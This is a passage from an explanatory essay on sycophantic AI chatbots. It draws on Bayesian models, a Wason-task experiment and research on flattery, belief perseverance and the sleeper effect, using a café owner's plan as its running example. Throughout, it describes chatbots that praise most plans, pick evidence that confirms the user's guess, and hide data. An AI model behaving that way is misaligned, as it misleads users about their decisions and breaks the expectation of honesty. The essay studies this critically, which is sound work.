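This is possible because Bayes's rule restricts only the average of the judge's later beliefs, which must equal her starting belief. The same is true of the café owner. The chatbot praises 95% of plans, and its praise raises her belief that her plan is good to 52.6%. In the other 5% of cases her belief falls to zero, so the average is still 50%. If she will sign the lease only when the plan is at least 52% likely to be good, the chatbot gets her to sign 95% of the time, even though she discounts its praise perfectly.

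However, the judge reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants out of 100 with or without the investigation. With it, she convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. So a flatterer can change the decisions of a fully informed, rational listener without making her wrong more often.

The comparison with chatbots is loose, because the prosecutor wants a particular verdict and can't hide what he finds, whereas the simulated chatbot supports whatever the user says and hides one of its two data points.

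### Evidence that fits the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a user who reasons well but doesn't know that the chatbot is selecting the evidence it shows her. She tells it her hypothesis, and it replies with an example of what she would expect to see if she were right. She treats the example as a random sample from the world.

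Suppose many such users are each 60% sure of claim A and 40% sure of claim B. About 60% of them mention A and receive examples typical of A, while the rest mention B and receive examples typical of B. Together, the users see exactly the mix of evidence that their beliefs led them to expect, and evidence like that doesn't change beliefs on average. In symbols,

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

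where h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew at the start and d₁ is the chatbot's example. The group's average belief in A stays at 60% however long the conversations last, whichever claim is true. But individual users keep hearing examples that fit their own hypotheses, so in the end about 60% of them are nearly certain of A and 40% are nearly certain of B. With honest samples, they would all have moved towards the truth.

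If the users knew how the chatbot chose its examples, they would learn nothing from them and wouldn't be misled either. They are mistaken only about the source, like the owner who believed in the 30% rate.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 online participants that a hidden rule determined sets of three numbers, and showed them 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many other rules fit, such as "increases by 2". Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT‑5.1 then gave them two more sequences, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions:

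| Group | Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Use a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Give sequences that contradict the guess but obey the rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Give sequences that fit both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
| Default | Run the game, with no advice on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

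People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming groups could be due to chance. Random sequences also worked better than ones chosen to contradict the guess, possibly because the contradicting sequences led people from one overly narrow guess to another. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increasing even numbers".

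Average confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 in the default group. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and 56.8 in the random group. The 62-point gap between the default and random groups therefore comes mostly from the drop in the random group. The ordinary chatbot made people only slightly more confident, but it failed to show them the surprising sequences that would have made them doubt their first guess.

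More people in the random group than in the confirming group failed to give a final confidence rating (16.1% against 1.8%), but too few did so to explain a fivefold difference in discovery. A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't tell participants how the chatbot chose its sequences. The experiment therefore shows how selected evidence affects people who don't know it was selected, but not how well they would correct for it if they knew. The game also had low stakes and involved even numbers, a subject few people feel strongly about.

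### What the models leave out

Even the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation knows exactly how often data points mislead. The informed user also knows how many the chatbot sees and how it chooses between them. Nobody knows these things about a real chatbot, so the researchers treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist flattery. For everyday use, a rough sense of a chatbot's usual slant may be enough. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026), users can correct for the slant they anticipate, and only sycophancy beyond that distorts their choices.

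Users in these models also have no source of information besides the chatbot. But the café owner can ask an accountant, count the cyclists herself or talk to the owners of the cafés that closed. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model in which outside evidence can reverse a false belief if the evidence is authentic and strong enough to overcome the feedback between user and chatbot.

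But checking answers can also encourage sycophancy, depending on which answers people check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company whose chatbot is less reliable on some topic than the company advertises. Users know the company's policy for how the chatbot reports its findings, and they sometimes check an answer against the truth. If they check all answers equally often, the company does best with a chatbot that exaggerates, because bold answers make the chatbot seem more reliable. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe, because users check those answers less often. For example, if an owner double-checks only bad news about her plan, companies have a reason to build chatbots that give her good news.

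All these models treat flattery as information. When the chatbot tells the owner that she is unusually good at reading the market, a perfectly rational listener asks only how often it says so to people who aren't. If she knows it says this to everyone, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her opinion of herself shouldn't change. She may still enjoy hearing it, and Bayes's rule doesn't cover how that enjoyment affects her judgment.

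## Discounted flattery and implicit attitudes

People have usually enjoyed a compliment by the time they decide it was empty. The enjoyment might end there, or it might leave a liking for the flatterer that affects what they do later. The best-known evidence that some liking remains comes from experiments with a department store leaflet. The researchers explained the results using the theory of dual attitudes.

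### The theory of dual attitudes

Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed the theory in 2000. They argued that when a person adopts a new attitude, it can override the old one without erasing it, so the person has both an implicit and an explicit attitude to the same thing. Most theorists had assumed, often without stating it, that the new attitude replaces the old one.

Suppose a man who grew up afraid of dogs has come to believe that his neighbour's dog is harmless. He pats it when he has a moment to think, but steps back if it runs up to him while he is on the phone. According to the theory, he acts on the considered attitude only if he has enough mental capacity to retrieve it and it is strong enough to override the automatic one.

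Psychologists who ask only for considered opinions would therefore notice that people had changed their minds but miss whatever remained of the old view. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues thought earlier studies may have exaggerated how easily attitudes change. They supported the theory mainly by reviewing existing research that fitted it.

With flattery, the two attitudes may form only seconds apart. A compliment produces a favourable reaction, and then the listener notices the motive and forms a cooler opinion. If the theory is right, discounting the compliment leaves the favourable reaction in place, and that reaction could return whenever she is hurried, distracted or no longer thinking about the motive.

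### The department store leaflet

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers at HKUST, tested this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). They asked participants to evaluate a new department store based on a leaflet that described what the store sold and praised readers for their sense of style and eye for high fashion. The praise was clearly impersonal, since the store had printed it without knowing how its readers dressed. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognized the praise as flattery from a store that wanted to sell them clothes.

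In one experiment, some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had no time limit. HKUST reports that the hurried participants gave far more favourable ratings, even of the store's sincerity. Chan and Sengupta treated the hurried ratings as implicit attitudes and the unhurried ones as explicit. The hurried ratings were also better predictors of how likely participants thought they were to shop at the store or join its club.

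In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately after reading, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose.

Chan and Sengupta then gave participants negative information about the store, such as a limited range of clothes or high prices. This lowered the considered ratings but not the quick ones. Participants who had first written about one of their good qualities were less affected by the flattery and gave lower quick ratings.

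At least one of the studies had a small sample. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, a magazine article about Sengupta's work, describes a study in which 55 students answered questions about the store, then reported their attitudes and buying intentions three days later. The article also claims that flattered people were more likely to "actually purchase" from the store, which is impossible because the store was fictional. The experiments measured ratings, intentions and a choice of coupon.

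### What the conclusion depends on

Chan and Sengupta concluded that the favourable reaction continues to exist alongside the discounted one and has more influence on later behaviour. This conclusion depends on four claims:

1. Readers recognized the flattery and discounted it.
2. The flattery made the quick ratings favourable, and not the hurry.
3. The quick ratings reflect a separate attitude that survives the discounting.
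4. This attitude explains why more people chose the flattering store after three days.

There is good evidence that readers discounted the flattery. They identified the motive, and their unhurried ratings were lower. The immediate coupon choice also suggests discounting. If the two stores were equally attractive apart from the flattery, people who discounted it completely would split about evenly, and 54% is close to that. Confirming that the stores were equally attractive would require knowing how people choose between them when neither leaflet flatters.

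Hurry alone is unlikely to explain the higher ratings, though people with no time to find fault with a store might just give it a decent score. The participants who had written about their good qualities were also in a hurry, yet they rated the store lower. In later experiments, hurry made people harsher.

Chan and Sengupta reported the experiments on envious onlookers in *Observing flattery* (2013). The compliment to the other customer seemed sincere, and observers who had time to think judged the salesperson favourably. Those who had to answer quickly were more negative, especially when the flattered customer resembled them, as one would expect if they were envious. One of the four experiments had 209 female students, according to *Flattery will get you everything*, a summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where Chan later worked.

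Under time pressure, targets of flattery rated the flatterer more favorably, while onlookers rated the flatterer less favorably. A general tendency to give high ratings when rushed can't explain both results. The quick ratings seem to reflect an early emotional reaction of pleasure in the target and envy in the onlooker.

### A second attitude or an unfinished correction

The early reaction may not survive as a separate attitude. A reader given five seconds may have started to correct for the flattery but run out of time. With another half-minute, she would have finished, and nothing of her first reaction would be left.

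This alternative fits a well-established theory that needs only one attitude. Fazio and Olson (2013), in *The MODE model*, distinguish spontaneous responses from deliberate ones. People deliberate only if they have both the motivation and the opportunity, including enough time and mental energy. Otherwise, their initial reaction determines the response. On this view, quick and slow ratings differ because people have done different amounts of thinking about the same attitude.

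A simple calculation shows how much an unfinished correction could explain. Suppose a reader would rate the store 4 out of 7 without any flattery. The flattery adds F points at first, and negative information takes away N points once she has fully considered it. If she has done a share s of the thinking by the time she answers, then

rating = 4 + (1 − s)F − sN

Let F be 2 and N be 1, and assume that she has done 20% of the thinking after five seconds and all of it when she has unlimited time. Let self-affirmation, the exercise of writing about one's good qualities, halve the pull of the flattery, so that F falls to 1. These made-up numbers give the following ratings:

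| Situation | Five seconds | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Flattery, then negative information | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Self-affirmation, then flattery | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The results match Chan and Sengupta's pattern: quick ratings are higher than slow ones, negative information lowers the slow rating by a full point but the quick one by only 0.2, and self-affirmation lowers the quick rating. The 0.2 drop would easily go undetected in an experiment with a few dozen students. Yet the reader in this calculation has only one attitude, and she completely removes the flattery's effect if she has time.

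Another reason the negative information is weak evidence is that five-second ratings could easily be less sensitive to facts about prices and stock, which people need time to weigh. *Dissociations between Learning Phenomena do Not Necessitate Multiple Learning Processes*, a study of how people learn to like things, points out that when something affects one measure but not another, the second measure may just be less sensitive to it.

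Sherman and Klein (2021), in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, criticize an assumption that researchers often make in this kind of inference, that a given type of test measures a given type of attitude, and that a given type of mental process produces that attitude. Each of these links needs its own evidence. Calling a five-second rating an implicit attitude assumes part of what the experiment was supposed to show. The rating is still an answer to a direct question, and five seconds is long enough to think "they just want my money".

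Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting readers finish their correction and then measuring their automatic reaction a few minutes later, preferably with a test on which they couldn't repeat their previous answer. The flattering store would keep some of its advantage if dual attitudes theory is right, and none if the correction had replaced the first reaction.

### What changed over three days

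The coupon experiment is harder to explain as an unfinished correction. Readers who had corrected for the flattery on the first day had no reason to still be correcting for it three days later, so something must have happened to the correction in the meantime.

Chan and Sengupta argue that the considered attitude becomes harder to retrieve with time, so the automatic one takes over. But the readers may instead have remembered that the store's leaflet was pleasant and forgotten that it was manipulative, then formed a new, more favourable opinion on the spot. Persuasion researchers call this kind of delayed rise the sleeper effect, and it doesn't require an automatic attitude.

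Researchers could help tell these explanations apart by reminding people after three days that the leaflet had flattered everyone to sell clothes. If people had only forgotten the reason for their doubt, the reminder should bring the doubt back even when they had to choose quickly. If a separate automatic attitude had survived, the reminder should work for people with time to think, but those who had to choose quickly should still lean towards the flattering store.

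There are also more mundane explanations. The flattering leaflet may have been more memorable because it was about the reader as well as the clothes, and people often choose the name they remember. Participants who chose immediately may also have avoided the coupon because they suspected the researchers were testing whether they would fall for the flattery. That suspicion would probably weaken over three days.

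In the last of the 2013 observer experiments, people who had watched a salesperson flatter someone else became more willing to buy a stylish, expensive pair of jeans instead of a cheaper, plainer pair. HKUST reports that they were especially willing after a delay. Chan and Sengupta explain that envy made observers want to feel stylish themselves, and that after the delay their hostility towards the salesperson no longer affected the purchase.

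The automatic reaction to the flatterer is supposed to gain influence over the choice with time in the coupon experiment but lose it in the jeans experiment. Both could be true, because the jeans also satisfied a wish to feel stylish that had little to do with the salesperson. But the theory would be more convincing if it predicted in advance which automatic reactions will gain influence and which will lose it.

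The size of the rise is uncertain too. If the coupon study had 55 participants, like the one described in HKUST's magazine, and split them evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point difference would run from about 2 to about 50 points. A study of that size with two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in ratings only if the difference were large, with a Cohen's d of nearly 0.8. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate it.

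No one appears to have published a replication of the leaflet experiments, which all come from one research team. This is a particular concern because other striking demonstrations of dual attitudes have not held up.

### The flashed words

The most famous of these demonstrations is *Of Two Minds* (Rydell, McConnell and colleagues, 2006). Participants read about how a person behaved while pleasant or unpleasant words flashed on the screen too briefly to read consciously. In some cases the words conflicted with the behaviour, so that a person who behaved well appeared with unpleasant words.

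The researchers measured considered attitudes by asking participants what they thought of the person. For automatic attitudes they used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures as fast as possible with two keys. A participant who sorts faster when the person shares a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones gets a score indicating a favourable attitude towards that person. Considered attitudes followed the behaviour, while automatic attitudes followed the flashed words. Participants could therefore say they liked the person while their test scores indicated dislike.

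Heycke, Haaf and Stahl tried to repeat this in 2018 with two registered replications, committing to a method before they collected the data. The automatic measure did not follow the flashed words in either one. After the first replication, they learned that the original experiment had used a different set of words, which might have explained that failure. They also noticed that some of the flashed words in the original had appeared in the descriptions that participants read consciously, so they reworded the descriptions to remove the overlap.

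A larger team then tested 593 people in four countries and three languages, flashing the words for 13 to 27 milliseconds. *Of Two Minds: A registered replication* reports overwhelming evidence against the split between considered and automatic attitudes, and calls the original effect "replicably non-replicable".

Heycke and colleagues note that other researchers had considered the 2006 study among the strongest evidence for theories of this kind, so its failure to replicate removes much of their support. This doesn't directly refute the leaflet experiments, because readers saw the compliments in the leaflet, and Chan and Sengupta didn't claim that unnoticed words can create an attitude. But their explanation does require that a person can hold both a favourable and an unfavourable evaluation of the same thing, and the 2006 study with flashed words is no longer a reason to believe this.

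### What defenders can still point to

Better support comes from experiments in which people consciously learn something and then have reason to revise it, as they do with flattery. Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) studied automatic preferences between imaginary social groups. People acquired these preferences easily, even when asked merely to suppose that one group was good and the other bad. But when the researchers tried to reverse the preferences with new information, people's stated preferences changed much more readily than their automatic ones. If discounting a compliment works like this reversal, the first reaction to the compliment should be hard to undo.

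*Effects of Nodal Distance on Conditioned Stimulus Valences Across Time* describes another experiment, which paired cartoon figures with pleasant and unpleasant sounds or words. Some figures appeared just before a sound began and others when it ended. In their considered ratings, people preferred figures that signalled the end of something unpleasant to figures that signalled the end of something pleasant. On the automatic measure, figures that had appeared with something unpleasant scored poorly whether they signalled its beginning or its end.

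A difference in sensitivity does not easily explain this, because the two measures gave opposite results. The automatic measure seems to have registered only that two things occurred together. By analogy, a store that appears next to "you have wonderful taste" could benefit from the association even among readers who understand why the compliment is there. The analogy is loose because the cartoon figures weren't trying to sell anything.

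A 2008 experiment by Ranganath and Nosek found a delay that parallels the three-day one. People formed an impression of one member of a group and then met another. Their automatic reactions carried the impression over to the newcomer at once, but their considered opinions did so only later, as if they had at first resisted judging one person by another and then stopped resisting. A 2015 project that repeated many psychology experiments got results that looked similar but missed the criterion for success set in advance. FORRT's *Implicit Attitude Generalization Occurs Immediately; Explicit Attitude Generalization Takes Time*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as failed. This near miss leaves the effect in doubt but gives little reason to think it is zero.

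De Schryver, Hughes and colleagues (2016) argue in *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable* that reliability has no fixed relationship with replicability. They are replying to critics who say that findings from automatic measures are bound to be hard to repeat because the measures are unreliable, meaning that the same person can get quite different scores on different occasions. An experiment tests whether groups differ on average, and a measure that ranks individuals poorly can still detect that difference. This is a reason not to dismiss automatic measures wholesale, but it does not support the flashed-word effect, which failed to appear with 593 participants.

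### Whether automatic reactions change behaviour

Chan and Sengupta also claimed that the automatic attitude influences behaviour more than the considered one. Research on automatic measures in general gives little support for this. Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 492 experiments, with 87,418 participants, that tried to change people's scores on such measures. WashU's *Change the bias, change the behavior?* reports that they found no evidence that changing the scores changes behaviour.

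*Experimentally Induced Changes in Implicit Measures Do Not Influence Behavior. Why?* (Lai, 2018) lists experiments on racial attitudes, gender stereotypes, self-esteem, personality and moral identity, so the result doesn't depend on one topic.

The lack of an observed influence on behaviour could still have several causes. Automatic reactions may have little influence on behaviour, or the experiments may have changed them too little or too briefly for an influence to show. The tests may also measure things other than automatic reactions. Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* quotes Lai as saying that the evidence can't yet distinguish between these explanations. Most of the experiments used brief procedures, and their participants were mainly university students.

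*Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, a 2022 editorial introducing a collection of research on the subject, concludes that these scores predict behaviour only weakly and add almost nothing to what people report about themselves. One reason it gives is that the scores also depend on other things, such as how well someone can overcome a biased association and find the correct key.

The quick ratings of the store predicted buying intentions better than the considered ratings did, which is surprising given this record. The reason may be that a quick rating of a store and a stated intention to shop there are both direct answers about the same store, so they have more in common than a sorting test and an action do. The better prediction also does not prove that the quick reaction caused the intention. People who love shopping might give a new store a high quick rating and also expect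 to shop there, whether or not it flattered them.

The coupon result compares what two groups chose, so it doesn't depend on the dispute over implicit measures. If it is correct, readers who had seen through flattery were more likely to favour the flatterer three days later than immediately afterwards. The dispute affects the explanation for this rise. The rise has also not been replicated, which limits how much one should trust it.

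### Self-affirmation as a defence

HKUST presents self-affirmation as a defence against flattery. Scientific American reports that the opposite exercise, writing about a part of their personality that they wanted to change, gave participants more favourable automatic reactions to the flattering store. This again suggests that flattery satisfies a wish to feel good about oneself.

Recognizing flattery may not weaken the pleasant reaction to it, because a reader who notices the motive corrects her opinion only after she has had that reaction. Self-affirmation, if it works, would weaken the reaction from the start, even if she didn't recognize the flattery. But she would have to do the exercise in advance, and people rarely know when someone is about to flatter them.

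The evidence for this defence has much the same limitation as the rest. It comes from quick ratings, so it doesn't establish that people who affirm themselves choose differently three days later. In the meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues, affirmation was among the procedures that changed automatic measures least. Those findings are only partly comparable, because the experiments were mostly designed to shift existing attitudes, while Chan and Sengupta tried to stop a new one from forming.

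If the self-criticism result is right, flattery should have the most influence on people who have just had reason to doubt themselves. The café owner might dismiss the chatbot's praise on an ordinary evening but be much more receptive to it on the day the bank rejects her loan application.

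## Two other ways an influence can outlast its refutation

A rejected compliment can keep its influence even on someone who has only one attitude to the flatterer. In belief perseverance, a person goes on believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false, often because she has since found other reasons to believe it. In the sleeper effect, a message gains influence some time after a person dismisses it, as she loses track of why she did. Psychologists have studied both mainly with test scores and persuasive texts, so applying them to flattery takes some guesswork.

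### The invented scores

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Hardly anyone knows how good they are at this, so the students had to rely on the experimenter's feedback. The experimenter told some that they had picked the real note in 24 of 25 pairs, and others that they had picked it in only 10. The researchers had assigned these scores at random in advance. After explaining this to the students, they asked them how well they thought they had really done. Students who had been given high scores still rated their ability higher than those who had been given low ones.

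The two experiments involved 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. In one, observers watched a student receive her score and then heard the researchers retract it, and they too kept their impression of her ability. Their own self-esteem wasn't at stake, so a wish to think well of oneself can't be the whole explanation.

A student with a high score was much like someone who learns that a compliment was empty. But she had no reason to doubt her score until the researchers explained, whereas people often suspect flattery as soon as they hear it. The experiment is therefore most relevant to a chatbot user who believes the praise for a while and later learns it was empty.

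Ross and colleagues also tried two kinds of debriefing, the explanation that researchers give participants after deceiving them. A plain debriefing, which only revealed that the scores were invented, left much of the false impression in place. A fuller one that also described belief perseverance generally removed the students' mistaken views of their own ability. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) note that most other early research also found that plain debriefings did not fully undo the effects of a deception.

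The café owner's friend could give her either kind. He could just show her that the chatbot also called a scrambled version of her plan excellent, or he could add that she has probably since thought of her own reasons for believing in the plan and should re-examine those too.

### Why the belief survives

The usual explanation is that people try to make sense of what they hear. A student who is told that she is good at spotting real suicide notes may remember that friends often confide in her. That memory still counts in her favour after the correction, as do the sunglasses customer's memories of a friend admiring her taste.

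In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave participants two case studies of firefighters, which suggested either that people who take risks make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Some participants wrote an explanation of the relationship. The researchers then told everyone that the cases were fictitious. Participants' beliefs survived, and the researchers concluded that explaining the relationship was part of the reason.

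*The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) reviews later experiments that support this account. In 1979, Fleming and Arrowood had some participants count backwards from 200 in threes between receiving a false score and learning it was false. This left them less time to explain the score, and they held on to it less. In another experiment, people who explained an outcome themselves showed more perseverance than people who read the researcher's explanations, even very convincing ones. If this applies to chatbots, "Your plan is excellent. What made you choose this street?" could have a more lasting effect than a list of the plan's strengths.

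Miketta's review includes an experiment in which just imagining an outcome produced as much perseverance as explaining it. It also includes a 2010 finding by Nestler that people who had to think of a few explanations kept their belief, while those who had to think of many could lose it altogether. A likely reason is that people who struggle to find a tenth explanation begin to doubt the other nine. The same happened with reasons for the opposite conclusion, where a few weakened the original belief but a long list did not. So the café owner might do better to name two ways her plan could fail than to try for ten.

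A plain debriefing may also fail because it doesn't tell people how well they really did. McFarland and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people who learn their score was false wonder what their real score is, and estimate it by starting from the false one. The friend's demonstration has the same weakness, since it shows that the chatbot's verdict was worthless but not how good the plan is. The owner may therefore start from "excellent" and adjust downwards too little.

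### Praise, insults and feelings

Perseverance may be stronger for praise than for criticism. Guenther and Alicke compared people who received false feedback with observers. Both groups held on to positive feedback equally after the researchers retracted it, but recipients gave up retracted negative feedback more readily than observers did. Apparently, people are somewhat motivated to drop an unflattering belief about themselves when given the chance, and have no such incentive when the belief is pleasant.

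Miketta's own experiments mostly tested insults. In five studies, participants received invented feedback about their intelligence, or about their attractiveness and likeability. Those who got negative feedback felt worse or saw more hostility in others, and learning that the feedback was false left these effects largely unchanged. Neither explaining the deception in person nor having participants write a self-affirming essay eliminated them, although that kind of exercise weakened the effect of flattery in Chan and Sengupta's experiments when people did it beforehand. Some effects lasted at least a day.

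These studies are good evidence that an ordinary debriefing can fail, but weaker evidence that people still believe what they were told, because an insult can spoil someone's day even if she is now certain that it was baseless. The follow-ups also ended within about two days, too soon to tell whether any effect would remain after a month.

Feelings can also survive a correction without any explanation to support them. In *Affective Perseverance*, Sherman and Kim (2002) taught participants invented meanings for Chinese characters, some pleasant and some unpleasant, then told them the meanings were wrong. According to Miketta, participants could remember the correct, neutral meanings but still preferred the characters they had first learned as pleasant. She also describes a study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who saw one face paired with a flattering biography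 and another with an unflattering one. Twenty days later, they remembered nothing of the biographies but still preferred the face paired with the flattering one.

These results resemble dual attitudes more than the suicide-note experiment does, because what people like doesn't match what they know. But a single attitude could also explain them. Someone who slightly likes a character may have no reason to change that attitude on learning that the character means "chair".

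### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, researchers measured the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The film's effect was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Carl Hovland and his colleagues first supposed that the soldiers had forgotten who made the film. Later experiments showed that people could often still name an untrustworthy source, so Hovland proposed that people remember both the message and the source but stop connecting them.

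*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets on messages that came with a reason for doubt, such as an untrustworthy author or a note that the conclusion was false. On average, persuasion rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first measurement and a later one. Opinions rose by the same amount in groups that had received no message, so there was overall no sleeper effect in the strict sense, where a message gains influence. But persuasion by messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations, so the gap between trusted and distrusted messages shrank.

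Under certain conditions, the dismissed message really did gain influence:

- *The reason for doubt came after the message.* When it came first, the average change was close to zero.
- *People were able and motivated to think about the message.* If the doubt came afterwards, persuasion rose by about 0.25 when the researchers had repeated the message, when its topic mattered to the audience, or when the audience already knew a lot about it.
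- *The message was convincing and the doubt was strong enough to cancel it at first.* A message that persuades people despite their doubts has less room to gain later.

The order may matter because readers form a picture of events as they read. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, readers who know from the start that a source is unreliable can take this into account in that picture. If they find out later, they store the doubt separately, and its connection to the picture fades.

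But an early warning doesn't necessarily leave people less persuaded. Kumkale and Albarracín found that in the conditions that favour a sleeper effect, the message at first raised persuasion by only 0.11 compared with no message. In the other conditions, which include every case where the doubt came first, it raised persuasion by 0.29. In the first group, the later rise of 0.25 brings the total to 0.36, so people who learn of the problem late may start out less persuaded than people warned early but end up about as persuaded. This comparison is rough because the averages come from different experiments.

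The café owner meets most of these conditions. She cares about her plan, knows it well and hears the praise every evening, and her friend's demonstration comes afterwards. But she has learned something about the chatbot as a source, and doubts about a source produced much weaker sleeper effects than notes saying the message was false (0.02 against 0.22). Timing explains part of this difference, since the notes always came after the message. When doubts about the source also came after the message, the effect was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.21).

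Kumkale and Albarracín also included only messages that contained arguments. "300 cyclists pass the site every day" is an argument that the owner could remember after forgetting its source. "You have a rare eye for the market" is only a compliment, so we can infer little from the meta-analysis about whether it would gain influence in the same way.

### Remembering the reason for doubt

In the 11 data sets that allowed a test, the sleeper effect was weaker in people who remembered the doubt, as it should be if the effect depends on losing track of it. Several of the experiments that gave the reason for doubt last found that fewer than 10% of participants could recall it later. In 1953, Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the source just before the delayed measurement. Persuasion fell by 0.21 among those reminded and rose by 0.11 among those not reminded, though each change on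 its own could be due to chance.

The effect of a label can fade in the same way. *Source memory for advertisements* reports that people found product claims much less credible when the claims were labelled as advertising, but that the label made far less difference when people rated the claims again later. Average credibility fell between the two ratings, so the gap may have narrowed because claims without the label lost more credibility, rather than because the advertisements became more convincing. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, likewise found that the warnings helped only briefly.

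A chatbot user may be less likely to forget her doubts about the source than someone who read a single article, because she is reminded of the chatbot whenever she opens it. The risk of forgetting seems greater once she has copied the chatbot's arguments into her business plan, where nothing shows that they came from a source that flattered her.

Weak arguments can gain influence too. Albarracín (2017) investigated a second kind of sleeper effect, in which a weak message from a credible source doesn't impress people at first but persuades them more later. A user who notices that a chatbot's reasons are weak might remember weeks later only that a very capable system praised her plan.

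### Three sets of predictions

Suppose the owner believes the chatbot's praise for an evening, and her friend then shows her the scrambled plan. The table shows what each theory predicts about her opinion of the plan, compared with what she would have thought without any praise. These predictions are not findings.

| Theory | At once | After a week | After a month | After a month, with a reminder of the flattery |
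|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual attitudes | Quick opinion too high, considered opinion corrected | Quick opinion too high, considered opinion starting to rise | Both too high | Quick opinion too high, considered opinion corrected |
| Belief perseverance | Both too high | Both too high | Both too high, unless she has forgotten her own reasons | No change |
| Sleeper effect | Both corrected | Both rising | Both too high, if she remembers the arguments better than the doubt | Both corrected |

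The timing is the least certain part. In the experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, the delay averaged 18 days, and its length made no clear difference, perhaps because people forget the arguments as well as the doubt. Dual attitudes theory doesn't specify how fast a considered opinion becomes harder to retrieve.

Of the three processes, only belief perseverance predicts that the owner's considered opinion will be inflated on the first evening. It doesn't predict a later rise, so it can't by itself explain why more of Chan and Sengupta's readers chose the flattering store after three days. The processes could also combine. The owner might keep some of her confidence because of reasons she thought of herself, and regain the rest as she forgets the demonstration.

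To separate these explanations, researchers could have a chatbot praise people's plans and then reveal that the praise was empty. They could ask for participants' quick and considered opinions of the plans that evening and again a month later, when half the participants would first be reminded that the praise was empty. A group that received no praise would provide a baseline. If considered opinions were still inflated on the first evening, the cause might be perseverance, or participants might just have underestimated how empty the praise was. Researchers could check this by giving some participants a distracting task between the praise and the revelation, as Fleming and Arrowood did. If perseverance is responsible, those participants should correct their opinions more fully.

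Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.25 between two groups with 80% probability takes about 250 people in each, and comparing the reminder's effect on quick and considered opinions could take more people. The typical sleeper-effect study had 27 people in the group given a reason for doubt.

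## Whether a flatterer without a motive is discounted at all

People usually doubt a compliment when they see what the speaker stands to gain. The men in North Carolina knew that their evaluator needed a favour, and the leaflet's readers knew that the store wanted to sell them clothes. A chatbot needs no favours and earns no commission, so if suspicion depends on finding a motive, its users may never discount its praise.

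### What motive a chatbot could have

One answer is that the chatbot has no motive. Its praise can still be worthless, just as a compliment in a fortune cookie is no evidence that the reader is wise, because the slip is the same whoever opens it. By Bayes's rule, the value of the chatbot's praise depends on how often it praises bad plans. Between people, a motive is a useful clue to that rate, since an employee awaiting a pay review probably praises more bad speeches than other people do. With a chatbot that clue is missing, so the café owner may not think about the rate at all, and might take the praise at face value because the chatbot has no reason to lie.

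The motive could also be the company's. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, quotes a *Science* paper which argues that there has been little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and it keeps them engaged. Mishra, in *AI's Honey Trap*, goes further and calls it a deliberate design decision, since companies could have made their chatbots neutral. But OpenAI said that it hadn't planned the flattery in its 2025 update and that it began to remove it within days.

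A would-be café owner who thinks about the company behind the chatbot has a reason to distrust pleasant answers in general, but little basis for deciding how much to discount its answer about her plan. Nobody at the company has read the plan or cares whether she opens the café. The company also wants her to find the chatbot useful, so it has a reason to make the chatbot accurate. Flattery from a clerk on commission is easier to correct for, because his motive makes one particular lie likely.

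The third possibility is that the flattery is a habit left over from training. The chatbot would then resemble a bathroom scale that reads two kilos light. Nobody suspects a scale of having a motive, and anyone who knows about the error can add the two kilos back. Users could correct for praise in the same way only if they knew how inflated it was and when. This account fits best with how developers train chatbots. It is also compatible with the second, because a company's commercial interest may explain why the habit persists.

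### Computers as social actors

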